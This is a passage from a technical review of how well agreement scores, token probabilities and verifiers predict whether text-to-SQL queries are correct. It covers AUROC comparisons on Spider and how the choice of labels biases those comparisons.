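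### Why agreement looks better with its own labels

The table also shows that each agreement score does better when the correctness labels come from the same databases used to form its groups. An invented example based on the Adam question shows how this happens. Out of 50 samples, 30 search for `'%Adam%'` and 20 correctly search for `'Adam%'`. One database has no authors called Adams, so both queries return the same count there. The test suite includes a database with Ansel Adams, where the counts differ.

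| Databases used to group the samples | Agreement score | Label from the first database | Label from the test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first database | 1.0 | Correct | Wrong |
| The test suite | 0.6 | Correct | Wrong |

On the first database, all 50 samples form one group and the answer counts as correct, so the high score looks justified. With the suite, the samples split into groups and the more common query counts as wrong, so the lower score looks justified too. The same scores look worse if the groups come from the first database and the labels from the suite, or the reverse.

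Jiamiao Liu and colleagues found this pattern in all 16 combinations of four agreement scores and four models. When they switched from Spider's own labels to suite labels, AUROC fell by 1.5 to 10.4 points for scores built on Spider's own database and rose by 1.1 to 7.3 points for scores built on the suite. Likelihood scores don't depend on any database, so regrouping the samples doesn't change an answer's score. Their AUROC can still change with the labels, but not because the labels and groups come from the same databases.

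Expert labels help show how much of the suite's advantage is real. When experts judged the queries from Kwai-AutoSQL-32B, suite-based agreement still led, with an AUROC of 0.697 compared with 0.627 for agreement on Spider's own database. For XiYanSQL, the figures were 0.575 and 0.560, and the interval for the difference included zero. On the same questions, suite labels had shown a lead of more than eight points for both models. The published expert comparison covers the two agreement scores, so it doesn't settle whether likelihood or agreement better predicts the experts' verdicts.

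Suite-based agreement also takes a lot of computation and setup. The suite has about 35 databases per schema, so checking 50 samples on all of them could take about 1,750 runs for one question. A company would first have to build such databases for its own schema.

### Are token-based methods generally better?

Dave and colleagues state in their November 2026 survey that methods using token probabilities are generally better calibrated and better at separating correct from wrong queries than methods using only the model's output. Entezari Maleki and colleagues' results support this, but part of the advantage they found on BIRD came from running the queries. Richardson found no clear difference between mean log-probability and textual agreement.

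The results on Spider-Realistic contradict the survey for three of four models. Agreement was 0.06 to 0.11 ahead of the better likelihood score even when the groups came from Spider's own database and the labels from the test suite, a combination that puts agreement at a disadvantage. Its lead therefore isn't just due to benefiting from its own labels. The claim about calibration also has little bearing on a system in use, because Platt scaling can remove most of the calibration error from either kind of score.

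The survey's comparison of token-based and output-based methods leaves out separate verifiers, which gave Richardson his best results. But a verifier isn't always better than agreement. The system Venkat and Anjali studied already had a model that checked each answer for faults, and its verdict ranked answers less well than agreement did in every test. Asking GPT-5.1 for the probability that its answer was right gave mixed results. Averaging that probability with agreement worked better than agreement alone, with an AUROC of 0.837 on Spider under model-judged labels, but the gain was smaller with execution-match labels.

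The way a system combines its signals also matters. That system's original score was the lower of agreement and a checklist result, and the checklist gave zero for any unsupported claim, even one in the commentary around a correct answer. On Spider, this step reduced AUROC from 0.725 to 0.565. Taking the minimum of a token score and a verifier's verdict could reduce AUROC similarly if either is often low for reasons unrelated to correctness.

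### What token probabilities could add to a verifier

None of these studies reports how much token probabilities add to a strong verifier. A rough estimate is possible if each signal's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for correct queries and one for wrong ones. Let d be the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If two signals have distances d₁ and d₂ and a correlation of r among queries with the same label, the best weighted sum of them has

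d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r × d₁ × d₂) / (1 − r²)

For GPT-4o and Claude, this predicts a combined AUROC of about 0.83, close to the 0.822 that Richardson measured. The next table applies it to GPT-4o (AUROC 0.770) and the mean log-probability (AUROC 0.669).

| Correlation r | Predicted AUROC of the combination |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.805 |
| 0.2 | 0.787 |
| 0.4 | 0.775 |
| 0.6 | 0.770 |

A weak signal can therefore help if its errors differ from the verifier's, though the actual gain may be smaller. Textual agreement ranks queries about as well as the mean log-probability, but when Richardson combined textual agreement with GPT-4o's verdict, AUROC fell from 0.770 to 0.754. The product of the token probabilities might add more because it also reflects query length, but this has not been tested.

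A team can measure how much token probabilities add to a verifier by fitting two logistic models, one to the verifier's score alone and one to the verifier's score and the token score together, and comparing them on new questions. With 800 questions, Richardson's interval for the gain from a second verifier extended about 0.02 to each side, so detecting a gain of 0.01 from token probabilities would probably take more than 3,000 labelled queries.
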